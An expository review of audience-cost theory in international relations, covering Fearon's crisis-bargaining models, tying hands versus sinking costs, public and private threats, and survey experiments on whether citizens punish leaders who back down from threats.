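# Public and Private Threats and the Audience-Cost Theory of Credibility

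## The problem of making a threat believable

In international politics, a threat is a government's statement that it will use force or do some other harm unless another government gives way. A threat works only if the other government believes it, but a government that is bluffing can say the same words as one that means them. Economists and political scientists have studied since the 1950s how an adversary could tell the two apart. One influential answer is audience-cost theory, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1994. According to the theory, public threats are more believable because citizens would punish a leader who made one and then backed down, and the adversary knows this. By that reasoning, a threat that citizens don't hear should have very little credibility, yet governments in crises still make such threats.

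### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

War is expensive, so two governments that end a war by dividing territory would both have done better to agree on the same division beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players who have to split $100. Either may go to war instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

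Let p be the probability that state A would win a war against state B, and let c_A and c_B be each state's costs of war relative to the value of the issue, with the whole issue worth 1. A prefers to war any settlement that gives it more than p − c_A, and B prefers to war any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Both costs are above zero, so p − c_A is always less than p + c_B, and Fearon calls the space between them the bargaining range. His assumptions are fairly weak. The governments must be able to divide the issue, or use side payments to the same effect, and their leaders must not be risk-seeking.

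Governments can miss this range because each knows things about itself that the other does not. Some of these things concern capability, meaning what a government is able to do to an adversary, whether or not it is willing. Capability affects p. Others concern resolve, meaning a government's willingness to fight or carry out a threat rather than concede. A government that badly wants the thing in dispute, or can bear losses easily, has a low c and high resolve.

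The problem appears in Fearon's example if A does not know whether war would cost B $20 or $40. A resolved B, with the lower cost, will fight rather than take less than $30, while an unresolved B will settle for anything over $10. A can offer $31, which B will accept either way, and keep $69. Or it can offer $11, which leaves A with $89 if B is unresolved and with a war worth $30 to A if B is resolved. Once A puts the chance of an unresolved B above about two in three, the low offer has the higher expected value. A can therefore reason correctly and still run a risk of up to about one in three of a war that both sides would have paid to avoid. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, call this choice a risk-return tradeoff.

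A cannot learn B's resolve by asking. Fearon adds a stage to his model in which B can announce anything about what it would fight for, at no cost to itself. If A demanded less after some announcements than after others, B would make whichever announcement produced the smallest demand, whatever its real resolve. A can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war does not change.

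Governments are usually tempted to exaggerate their willingness to fight, because seeming readier to fight gets them a better settlement. But a government may also hide its strength to avoid spoiling a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. He had better grounds for his estimate, because Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia and Japan's leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Russia made no real concessions in the exchange of proposals in 1903. Fearon grants that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment, and offers the case as a plausible illustration.

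Fearon uses July 1914 as an example of leaders disbelieving an opponent's statements of resolve. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, or even threatening language. The warning was true but had little effect. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had discounted such threats in advance, writing to his ambassador in London three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". How much this mattered to the outcome depends on whether Germany's leaders wanted the war, which historians have long disputed. If they did, as Fritz Fischer and his followers hold, they had less use for an accurate reading of Russia's resolve.

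### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if making it falsely carries no greater penalty than making it truthfully. Thomas Schelling, an economist then at Yale, illustrated the problem and a way out of it with a house sale in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He can tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit, but any buyer would say that. Suppose instead that he signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can work this out and must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

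The forfeit has to be large enough to deter bluffing. A buyer who valued the house at $30,000 could sign the same contract, find that the seller wouldn't go below $19,000, pay both the price and the forfeit, and still come out $6,000 ahead. For governments, a costly signal is a statement or act that a government without resolve would find too costly to copy, and a small cost may not meet that test. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found something similar in experiments on how people judge credibility. For three of the four kinds of cost he tested, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a costless one, and belief rose only when the cost was high.

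A public commitment can change what someone will do or reveal what he was already willing to do. Schelling's buyer would have paid $20,000 for the house, and his bet changes what he will pay without revealing how much he wants it. Fearon's governments, by contrast, are trying to show a willingness to fight that they already have. Tarar and Leventoğlu modeled bargaining over a divisible issue, where a public commitment can do either, and found that its use as leverage interfered with its use as a signal. To distinguish himself from a bluffer, a resolved leader had to commit publicly to so large a share that no settlement acceptable to both sides remained, and war followed. If he committed to less, the bluffer copied him. In some versions of the model, commitments lowered the risk of war by forcing the other side to make a better offer, without teaching it anything about resolve. A public threat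 that succeeds is therefore weak evidence that the adversary learned something from it.

The result that cheap talk carries no information does not always hold. Fearon notes that it changes if governments expect to meet again in similar disputes often enough for a reputation to be worth protecting. It also assumes a single issue. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that cheap talk about several issues at once can be informative even when cheap talk about one issue is not.

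### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments cannot back their threats by signing enforceable bets with other countries, so they need other ways to make a signal costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) classifies these by when the leader bears the cost. Tying hands means making it more costly to back down later, so the leader bears the cost only if he retreats. Sinking costs means bearing a cost immediately, whatever happens later, to show that the stakes matter.

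A public pledge makes it harder for a leader to back down. In the televised address of 22 October 1962 that made the Cuban missile crisis public, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. The declaration was easy to make, and whatever force it had came from the damage Kennedy would have done to his standing and his hold on office by ignoring it. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling thought that merely affirming such a policy must have made full-scale war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

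Mobilising an army is the standard example of sinking costs. The government spends money calling up, moving and feeding reservists, and it will not get that money back if the crisis ends quietly. A government that cared little about the issue would hesitate to spend so much, so the adversary learns something about how much this one cares. But in the pure case, the spending does not change how attractive fighting is compared with giving way, so the government remains as free to retreat as it was before.

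Real mobilisations seldom fit the pure case, as Fearon acknowledged. Moving troops to the border also raises the chance of winning, which ties a government's hands by making fighting more attractive relative to retreat. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Slantchev modelled both effects together and found that leaders could bluff, whereas they do not in the pure models of either kind. Unless a government mobilises in complete secrecy, its citizens also see the army move and may object if it returns without achieving anything. Quek points out that Fearon interpreted President Clinton's mobilisation against Haiti as a military act that also made it politically harder to retreat. Quek also argues that two kinds of signal are too few. Some costs fall due later whether or not anyone backs down, such as the yearly upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Others are paid up front,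 but the government can recover them if it carries out its threat.

Leaders can tie their own hands without a domestic audience. Schelling's favourite image is the army that burns the bridge behind it, and his modern example is Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, close to the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so hard that they would have had to fight if attacked, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Reiter, summarising this line of thought, adds binding alliance treaties, brinkmanship and even giving a computer the power to start a war. Unlike a pledge of reputation, which needs witnesses, an island garrison only has to be visible to the enemy.

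All these methods are dangerous, because an act that is too risky for a bluffer is usually risky for an honest government too. Fearon concludes that a rational government may choose to run a real risk of war to show that it would fight, so costly signals can raise the chance of war by miscalculation as well as lower it.

### From public to private

Schelling had observed by 1956 that negotiators often pledge their reputations by making public statements to stir up opinion at home that will allow no concessions. The tactic fails, he wrote, if either the initial offer or the final outcome is secret. Citizens can hold a leader to a promise only if they know both what he promised and what he settled for. It therefore matters who hears a threat. The adversary and the citizens of both countries hear a public threat, while a private threat reaches only the adversary's government, through an ambassador,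 a letter or a conversation between leaders.

There are degrees between a public threat and a private one. On 16 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to agree on a confidential correspondence. He wanted the letters to be "wholly private", so that neither side would show them to reporters or even allude to them in public (Katagiri and Min 2018, *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*). Kennedy thus distinguished between complete secrecy, a public hint and disclosure.

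A government can take a middle course between public and private threats by announcing that it has delivered a warning without saying what the warning was. Its citizens then know that their leader has made a threat, but not what would count as backing down. By Schelling's test, most of the pledge is missing, and the leader can describe almost any outcome as the one he demanded. His freedom to do so is limited, though, because the adversary's government has the actual words and can publish them if he retreats.

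Private threats also leak. In 1959 Khrushchev told the visiting American Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, the tanks would burn and "our rockets will fly automatically". Harriman published an account of the meeting that July in *Life*, an American magazine whose readers had no means of punishing Khrushchev for a bluff. A leak makes it harder for a leader to back down only if it reaches people he answers to. Some of those people may already have been in the room. According to Harriman, Khrushchev's colleagues around the table chorused the word "automatically", so even a private threat can have a small domestic audience. A leader who expects a leak also has some reason to choose his private words as if they were public, although he cannot be sure when or in what form they will come out.

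The standard theory implies that wholly private statements are the least credible signals. Katagiri and Min spell out the ranking: private statements are less credible than actions, and actions are at most as credible as public statements. A statement made to an ambassador moves no troops and, if it stays secret, gives voters nothing to punish. This ranking is hard to reconcile with what governments do. Russia sent its warning of July 1914 through the German ambassador, and Kennedy, with Berlin at stake, asked for more secrecy, even though publicity was supposed to make a president's word credible. Some of this private talk may never have been meant to prove resolve, and Kennedy's letter speaks of an informal exchange of views, free of Cold War polemics. But the Russian foreign minister was plainly trying to make Berlin believe him, and if secret threats carry no risk for the sender, he had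 no reason to expect this to work. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, doubts that they are riskless, since a threat can rupture the whole relationship between two states, which a government with little resolve has reason to avoid.

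## Audience costs: Fearon's argument for public threats

The standard theory gives private statements little credibility because they carry no audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a public threat. Fearon (1994) introduced the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* and modelled how it works between two governments in a crisis.

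### What counts as an audience cost

An audience cost is the extra political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. It doesn't include the blame for losing what was in dispute, since voters may hold the loss of a province against a leader who never threatened to fight for it. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) therefore compares a leader who backs down with one who stayed out of the dispute, rather than with one who got what he wanted.

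Suppose that a president would have 55% approval if he ignored an invasion abroad, 62% if he threatened the invader and the invader withdrew, and 43% if he threatened and then did nothing. His audience cost is 12 points, the difference between 55 and 43. The other 7 points of the 19-point gap between success and failure come from losing the stakes, and he would also have missed out on them if he had ignored the invasion.

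Whether he carries out the threat depends on how backing down compares with fighting. If war would leave this president with 40% approval and backing down would leave him with 43%, he would still rather back down. If backing down would leave him at 35%, he has reached lock-in, the point at which backing down is worse for him than war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) estimated how much approval American presidents would lose by backing down and by fighting. They found that audience costs could be so large relative to the approval lost by fighting that, in some circumstances, a president would be sure to prefer a war he would not win.

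### A bluff in numbers

Tomz describes the basic situation as a short game. Leader A decides whether to challenge leader B over something B holds. If A does, B concedes or resists, and if B resists, A either fights or backs down. In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 to A, who gets 0 if he stays out. War is worth −30 to him if he is irresolute and +20 if he is resolute, after allowing for his chances of winning. A resolute leader fights when B resists, whatever his citizens think, so audience costs affect only what an irresolute leader does.

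With an audience cost of 20, an irresolute leader who meets resistance backs down, because backing down is worth −20 to him and fighting is worth −30. If p is the chance that B concedes, a bluff is worth 100p − 20(1 − p) to him on average, which is positive when p exceeds 1/6. With an audience cost of 50, he fights instead, because −30 is better than −50. His threat is then worth 100p − 30(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 3/13, or about 0.23.

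Raising the audience cost from 20 to 50 discourages fairly few threats, because an irresolute leader can escape it by fighting and so never loses more than 30. The bigger effect is on B. Suppose B gets 100 from keeping the prize, 0 from conceding and −40 from war, and initially thinks A is as likely to be resolute as not. B will concede only if it believes the chance that A would fight is at least 5/7.

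If backing down carried no audience cost, irresolute leaders would bluff so often that B would always resist. With a cost of 20, irresolute leaders bluff 40% of the time and B concedes to one threat in six, because at those rates neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour. With a cost of 50, either kind of leader would fight if B resisted, so B always concedes.

In this last case the threat is completely credible, but B learns nothing about how much A wants the prize, because every leader would have made the same threat. The public commitment works as leverage, as it did for Schelling's house buyer. A threat would reveal resolve if B were quite likely to prefer war to conceding. Once the chance of concession fell below 0.23, only resolute leaders would make threats.

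### The war of attrition

Real crises build up over days or weeks, so Fearon models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which the side that holds out longer wins the prize. Once the dispute becomes public, each leader can attack, back down, or escalate at any moment. Escalating means holding out while the confrontation grows. The crisis ends as soon as either leader attacks or backs down.

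Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model compactly. The prize is worth v to each state. If either attacks, war follows and state i suffers a loss of w_i, net of anything it might win. If state i backs down at time t, its opponent takes the prize and i incurs an audience cost of a_i × t, where a_i is the rate at which that cost mounts (Özyurt writes c for this rate). In an ordinary war of attrition both contestants bear costs for as long as they hold out, but in Fearon's version only the leader who eventually backs down does, so escalation ties his hands without sinking any costs. Every w_i is above zero, so no leader in this model would choose war over having stayed out of the dispute, unlike the resolute leader in the example of the bluff, who was glad to fight.

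Suppose first that each leader knows everything about the other. Each would lose 50 by going to war, and audience costs grow by 2 a day in state 1 and 1 a day in state 2. State 1's leader would therefore reach lock-in on day 25, and state 2's on day 50. After day 25 state 1 would never back down, so state 2 would have to. State 2's leader can foresee this, and waiting would only increase his audience costs, so he backs down at the start.

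A crisis lasts longer if each leader knows his own loss from war but can only estimate the other's. Fearon shows that it then has a horizon, a time T after which nobody backs down. A leader backs down at some point before T if his loss from war would be greater than his audience cost at T, and otherwise he never does. Nobody attacks before T, because the loss from war is the same whenever it starts and the opponent may still back down. After T each leader knows that the other will not back down, so he gains nothing by waiting and they fight.

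Leaders who will eventually back down hold out in the meantime because the other side might quit first. If a leader's audience costs mount at 2 a day and the prize is worth 100, waiting one more day at the start is worthwhile only if his opponent has about a 2% chance of giving way that day. Özyurt's general formula for the rate at which state i backs down is a_j / (v + a_j t), where a_j is the rate at which the other state's audience costs mount, v is the value of the prize and t is the time elapsed. Each side's rate of quitting therefore depends on its opponent's audience costs, and it falls with time. By day 50 the same leader needs only a 1% chance per day, because winning would then also save him an audience cost of 100.

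In another invented case, the leaders learn about each other from their refusal to back down. The prize is still 100 and the rates are still 2 and 1 a day, but each state's loss from war is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. Özyurt's formula puts the horizon at about day 37, when the audience cost has reached 73 in state 1 and 37 in state 2. Before the crisis, state 1's leader sees a 37% chance that his opponent will never back down. Many of the other possible opponents would give way at the very start, so if his opponent has not, the chance rises to 58%. It reaches 81% by day 20 and 100% at the horizon. State 1's leader has then learned his adversary's true preferences, but in about 27% of such disputes neither leader is willing to back down, and the states go to war.

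State 2 likewise sees a 73% chance that state 1's leader will never back down, twice the figure for its own leader. Fearon's main result is that the side that can generate greater audience costs is always less likely to back down. The more sensitive its leader is to those costs, the better he can expect to do in the dispute. Fearon concluded that any leader, democratic or authoritarian, would want to be able to generate audience costs, but he suggested as a plausible working hypothesis that democracies are better at it.

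### Why known strength has no direct effect

Fearon also found that publicly observable military capabilities and interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. This is surprising, because a stronger state has less to fear from war and should hold out longer. To see why it happens, suppose that state 2 in the invented case becomes stronger, and both governments know that its largest possible loss from war has fallen from 100 to 50.

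Before the change, if neither leader had given way at the start, state 2 had a 42% chance of backing down later and state 1 a 27% chance. After the change, those chances fall to 38% and 24%. State 2 is still more likely to back down, even though war would hurt it half as much, because its audience costs still rise more slowly. Its new strength reverses which state sometimes gives way at the start. The weaker state 2 did so 37% of the time and state 1 never did, but against the stronger state 2, state 1 does so 19% of the time and state 2 never does.

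Leaders consider publicly known information when they decide whether to enter a dispute. A weak government that defies a strong one despite the known odds is therefore probably unusually determined, and its determination makes up for its weakness. Fearon examined this kind of selection in a companion article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), which tested hypotheses about observable power and interests on 58 disputes from a dataset by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), he argued that a long quarrel over how often deterrent threats succeed arose because classical deterrence theory did not account for how states select themselves into disputes.

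The result applies to capabilities that both sides knew about before the crisis. If a government reveals a new weapon during a crisis, its adversary has not already taken that weapon into account, so Fearon's reasoning does not imply that the revelation will have no effect.

### From threat to concession

For the argument to hold in a real crisis, five things must be true. Citizens must hear a clear threat, and they must be ready to punish a leader who retreats from it. The leader must fear that punishment, and the adversary must recognise that fear. Finally, the adversary must prefer conceding to fighting. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

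In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a reply to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Slantchev describes leaders who try to avoid audience costs by making threats vague enough to deny later, or by arranging a settlement so that nobody can tell whether they gave anything up. He points out that these evasions are consistent with the theory, because a leader who expected no punishment for backing down would not need them. But a leader who evades the audience cost also loses whatever credibility it would have given his threat.

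It is less obvious why citizens would punish a retreat. Fearon pointed to domestic political opponents who deplore the country's loss of credibility, face or honour. Tomz lists other scholars who expect no audience cost, either because citizens understand that bluffing can be sensible or because they care only about how the crisis turned out. Citizens might even reward a leader for trying. Fearon suggested that if citizens could write a contract for their leader, they would want one that punished him for escalating and then backing down, since it would strengthen his bargaining position abroad. But they might not want to enforce it after a bluff had failed, because punishing the leader would not recover the prize and he may have been right to try.

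Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, complained that most studies assumed these costs without explaining how they arise. In his account, citizens punish a leader for a policy they would not have wanted if they had known as much about it as he did. They therefore need someone to inform them, but the opposition has political motives for what it says, and the media can be inaccurate or biased. A government's audience costs thus depend partly on the quality of its country's news sources.

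Citizens' willingness to punish a retreat can deter a leader only if the leader expects to be punished. A leader might misread his voters, believe he can persuade them, or be about to leave office anyway. Tomz treats voters' attitudes and leaders' expectations as separate questions, and he presented his scenarios to members of the British Parliament as well as to the public.

The adversary acts on what it believes the audience cost to be. Suppose that A's audience cost in the game with the prize of 100 is 50, but B thinks it is 20. B will resist five threats in six because it expects many leaders to back down, but every leader it resists will fight. An irresolute A then ends up in a war worth −30 to A and −40 to B, which neither would have entered knowingly. Audience costs that the adversary underestimates are more dangerous than none at all, because without them the irresolute leader would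 have backed down.

Slantchev writes in *Military Threats* that a successful threat has to persuade the opponent that force is sufficiently likely and make fighting sufficiently unpleasant compared with meeting the threatener's demands. If B would rather fight than lose the prize, it will fight even if it does not doubt the threatener's resolve. Audience costs can persuade B that force is likely, but the threatener still needs enough military capability to make war worse for B than the concession.

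### What the model assumes

In the reply to Trachtenberg, Slantchev reduces Fearon's original theory to a list of premises:

1. Backing down in a crisis costs a leader something beyond the stakes he concedes.
2. This cost increases as the crisis escalates.
3. It can become so large that war is preferable to a concession.
4. Leaders have no other way of coercing each other.
5. A leader who tries to coerce his opponent does not make it more costly for the opponent to concede.

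None of these premises concerns democracy. If all of them hold, escalation can commit a leader to fighting. The resulting risk of war discourages bluffing, so the other side can learn something from his willingness to escalate. Slantchev adds that the model contains only two states, which never deal with each other again, and that it would take further analysis to show which premises the conclusions need.

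It is harder to explain why audience costs would keep rising during a crisis than why they exist at all, since a leader who backs down on the third day has broken his word as much as one who backs down on the thirtieth. Slantchev knows of only one process that would make the costs rise. The public may grow more belligerent as the crisis goes on, often because the leader has been persuading it that firmness is necessary. If he then backs down, citizens may punish him for acting against what they now want, even if they don't mind the inconsistency. Özyurt suggests another process. A hard line can win a leader support at home and a reputation with other rivals, and these benefits may grow as more people come to believe in his resolve. He gives them up if he backs down, so he loses more the longer he has held out.

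Slantchev also doubts that audience costs are often large enough to make war the better choice, and writes that leaders "barely have access to" such means in practice. Trager's estimate is evidence against this, but it concerns approval, and a leader deciding on war also has to consider the dead, the expense and the chance of defeat. If Slantchev is right, most audience costs are closer to the 20 in the example of the bluff, where threats succeeded one time in six, than to the 50, where they always succeeded.

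The last two premises are plainly false as descriptions of the world. Governments can move troops and send private messages as well as make speeches, and public pressure can constrain the opponent too. Slantchev takes an example from Fearon's own evidence. In 1755, Britain's public troop movements made it harder for the French as well as the British to back down. Shuhei Kurizaki later allowed for this in a model where leaders can choose between public and private threats, and some choose private ones.

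Simplifications like these are normal in a formal model, and Slantchev does not think they discredit it. Fearon assumed escalating audience costs and worked out their consequences, which follow from any process that produces such costs, whatever reasons citizens have for punishing a retreat.

### When larger audience costs backfire

Özyurt keeps almost all of Fearon's model but changes the uncertainty. With probability z a leader is stubborn and will never back down, however great the loss from war, perhaps because he is convinced that nobody at home would ratify a concession. Otherwise he is flexible, and will bluff or back down as it suits him. If two states differ only in that audience costs rise faster in state 1, state 1 always has the advantage in Fearon's model, but in Özyurt's it does only if v/w, the value of the prize divided by the loss from war, is greater than z/(1 − z), the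 odds that a leader is stubborn.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the loss from war is 50, and audience costs grow by 2 a day for state 1 and 1 a day for state 2. If stubborn leaders are uncommon (z = 0.2), state 2 backs down immediately 70% of the time, much as Fearon would expect. If z is 0.7, state 2 never backs down immediately, and state 1 does so 15% of the time. The value of z above which state 1 loses its advantage also depends heavily on the loss from war, and it falls to 0.2 if that loss is four times the value of the prize.

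State 1 loses out because each side's rate of quitting depends on the other's audience. A flexible leader in state 1 loses a lot for each day he waits, so he will wait only if flexible leaders in state 2 are dropping out quickly. They are, so a state 2 leader who is still holding out soon looks stubborn. With z at 0.7, state 1 is certain by about day 21 that such a leader is stubborn, four days before state 1's own audience costs would have locked it in. Flexible leaders in state 1 have to give way by then, and half of them do so at the start.

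The two models differ because they explain leaders' stubbornness differently. In Fearon's model, audience costs make leaders stubborn, so the state with the stronger audience always has more leaders who will never retreat. Özyurt's model has leaders who are stubborn for other reasons, and a strong audience doesn't make more of them stubborn. Real leaders are probably stubborn for both kinds of reason, so the size of Özyurt's effect remains unknown.

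Özyurt separates the level of audience costs from the speed at which they rise. He finds that a state with higher costs throughout always benefits, but a state whose costs rise faster may not. He does not regard his result as an argument against audience costs. A free press is one factor he says might make costs rise faster, because it turns escalation into political pressure more quickly. *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* extends the analysis to more kinds of rising cost and adds an opening stage in which the players choose how fast their own costs will grow.

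Larger audience costs can also raise the risk of war. They make escalation more dangerous, so leaders escalate less often, but each escalation is more likely to end in fighting. For example, if the share of disputes that leaders escalated fell from 40% to 30%, but the chance of war after escalation rose from 10% to 20%, the overall risk of war would rise from 4% to 6%. Slantchev finds that when governments can make military threats, a crisis between two states with high audience costs may well be the most dangerous kind.

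Slantchev gives the Sino-Indian War of 1962 as an example. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had negotiated with China over the border in secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The outcry was so strong that his government refused the concessions China wanted and even tried to push back the Chinese, who were militarily stronger. Slantchev argues that China concluded Nehru had committed himself to conceding nothing, and attacked to show India that its policy was foolish. The public commitment was credible, but China preferred fighting to giving way, so it took the commitment as a reason to attack. Nehru had not been trying to use his citizens' anger as a signal, since he had not chosen to make the dispute public.

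*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018) estimates each country's audience costs from a model of how disputes escalate over time, instead of using a stand-in such as democracy. A country with higher audience costs starts more conflicts, because these costs help it to stand firm and make its opponent back down. But they also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it. In the estimates this second effect is stronger, so larger audience costs would mean more peace worldwide. The finding depends on the model of escalation, since nobody can observe the penalty a leader would have faced for a retreat he never made.

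## Survey experiments on whether citizens punish empty threats

Audience-cost theory depends on citizens punishing leaders who back down from threats. This punishment is hard to observe in the historical record because of the selection problem. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down avoid making empty threats, so it seldom happens, and those who do back down usually expected little punishment. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco note that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. Political scientists have tried to avoid the problem by using survey experiments. They describe an imaginary crisis to many people, randomly vary what the president says and does in it, and ask whether he handled it well.

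### Tomz's experiment

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) presented what he called the first direct evidence of audience costs. In 2004 he surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults over the internet. Each respondent read one of two versions of a story about a country that sent its military to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out of the conflict, and in the other he threatened to use force but did not carry out the threat. In both, the invader conquered its neighbour and the United States did nothing to stop it, so the only systematic difference between the two groups was the threat.

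Tomz also randomly varied the background so that the results would not depend on the details of a single crisis. The scenarios differed in whether the invader was strong or weak, in its motives and political system, and in whether the conquest would affect the safety and economy of the United States.

Among respondents who read that the president made an empty threat, 49% disapproved of how he handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22.

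In further versions, the president went beyond verbal threats before he backed down, and Tomz found that the audience cost increased with the level of escalation. Trager and Vavreck point out that this increase appeared only once fighting had begun. Adding a show of force to a verbal threat made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with Fearon's war-of-attrition model, in which leaders raise their audience costs step by step before anyone fights.

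Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved. According to the summary in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61% without those who also thought him incompetent for misreading the situation. Most worried about the country's international reputation for resolve, and a minority simply valued honesty.

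The experiment may overstate how much citizens punish an empty threat compared with silence. In this kind of survey, the president who stays out has usually promised to do so, and some respondents may give him credit for keeping his word. Levy and colleagues recognise that a president could instead say nothing, but they too used an explicit promise to stay out.

### Specific threats and lost wars

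Trager and Vavreck tested whether a president can choose the size of his audience cost before any fighting starts. In their first experiment, part of a large survey around the 2006 congressional elections, 10,400 respondents read about a foreign government that massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour and eventually invaded. A president who had said the United States would stay out received 40% approval. Approval was 25% if he did nothing after saying the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion, and 16% if he did nothing after saying the US military would protect the smaller country.

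A president can therefore raise the audience cost with words alone. Trager and Vavreck expected this from real cases. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush declared that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", which left him some room to decide how to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, and everyone would have noticed if one had got through. A president can also limit his losses by choosing vaguer words, so an adversary has good reason to listen to how precisely he commits himself, although even the president who made the vague statement lost 15 points in the experiment.

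Their second experiment, with 2,500 registered voters in October 2008, covered every ending of the standard crisis game, including war. Approval was 35% for a president who stayed out and 24% for one who promised military protection and then did nothing. If he kept the promise, fought for a year, lost more than 4,000 American troops and failed to drive the invader out, approval was 40%. If he succeeded with the same losses, it was 55%. Approval was highest when the invader withdrew after the threat, although the difference between that and a won war was too small to be sure of.

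A single specific threat is enough to produce lock-in, as measured by approval, because a president who then fights is more popular than one who retreats, whether the war is won or lost. However, both hypothetical wars killed about the same number of Americans, and a president who lost a far bloodier war might not get 40% approval.

The president's party affected how respondents judged a lost war. A Democrat who fought and lost had 47% approval and 34% disapproval, while a Republican had 34% approval and 53% disapproval. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters think Democrats are reluctant to use force, and so are more willing to believe that a Democrat's war was necessary. The survey was run in October 2008, an unusual time because President George W. Bush was deeply unpopular and the war in Iraq was still going on. After the election they therefore ran a follow-up with 664 students, in which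 the president was always a Democrat but had a reputation as either a hawk or a dove, and the results were similar. Party had no effect on the basic audience cost. An adversary might therefore be right that a president would lose support by retreating, but misjudge how much he would lose by fighting.

### Inconsistency and belligerence

If citizens dislike a leader who says one thing and does another, they should also object when he promises to stay out of a war and then enters it. Levy and colleagues give the example of Abraham Lincoln, who promised in his 1861 inaugural address not to invade the seceding Southern states. By the end of June, after the attack on Fort Sumter, he was holding councils of war to authorise an offensive in Virginia.

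To test this, they recruited 2,226 Americans in the summer of 2014 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The sample was much younger than the population and included more men and graduates, though the results were similar within these subgroups. Respondents again read about one country invading another. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either kept his word or broke it. In two of the six versions, he broke his word after receiving new information.

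| What the president said | What he then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| He would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| He would stay out | Used force | 41% |
| He would stay out | Used force after new information | 51% |
| He would use force | Used force | 53% |
| He would use force | Stayed out | 29% |
| He would use force | Stayed out after new information | 65% |

A president who broke a threat scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out as promised, and a president who broke a promise to stay out scored 12 points lower than one who fought as threatened. Levy and colleagues conclude that citizens care about consistency, but had no theory that predicted the difference between the two penalties.

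They suggest two explanations. Respondents may have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", so a president who later intervened had not clearly broken his word. Respondents may also have assumed that he had learned something new. When the survey mentioned no new information, respondents who read that the president had gone to war after promising to stay out were 8 percentage points more likely to believe he had received some than respondents who read that he had abandoned a threat.

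A third possibility is that some citizens dislike threats of force in themselves. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, divide the loss of approval into an inconsistency cost, which is disapproval of a leader for not doing what he said he would do, and a belligerence cost, which is disapproval of him for having threatened force at all. The gap that Tomz measured contains both costs, because he compared a president who makes an empty threat with one who stays out and never threatens force.

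The two costs affect credibility differently. A leader incurs the inconsistency cost only if he backs down, so it ties his hands. The belligerence cost is a sunk cost, because he loses approval as soon as he makes the threat and doesn't regain it by fighting.

The figures from Levy and colleagues can be used to split the audience cost roughly into a penalty for inconsistency and a penalty for threatening force. Suppose that respondents dislike a broken threat and a broken promise to stay out equally, by an amount I, and also dislike a threat of force by an amount T. A president who abandons a threat loses I + T compared with one who keeps a promise to stay out, so I + T = 22. A president who breaks a promise to stay out is inconsistent but has made no threat, so he loses only I − T compared with one who carries out a threat, and I − T = 12. I is then 17 points and T is 5, so about three quarters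 of the audience cost would come from inconsistency and tie a president's hands. But four approval figures are too few to test whether respondents dislike both kinds of inconsistency equally. If they excused the president who went to war because they assumed he had new information, T could be zero.

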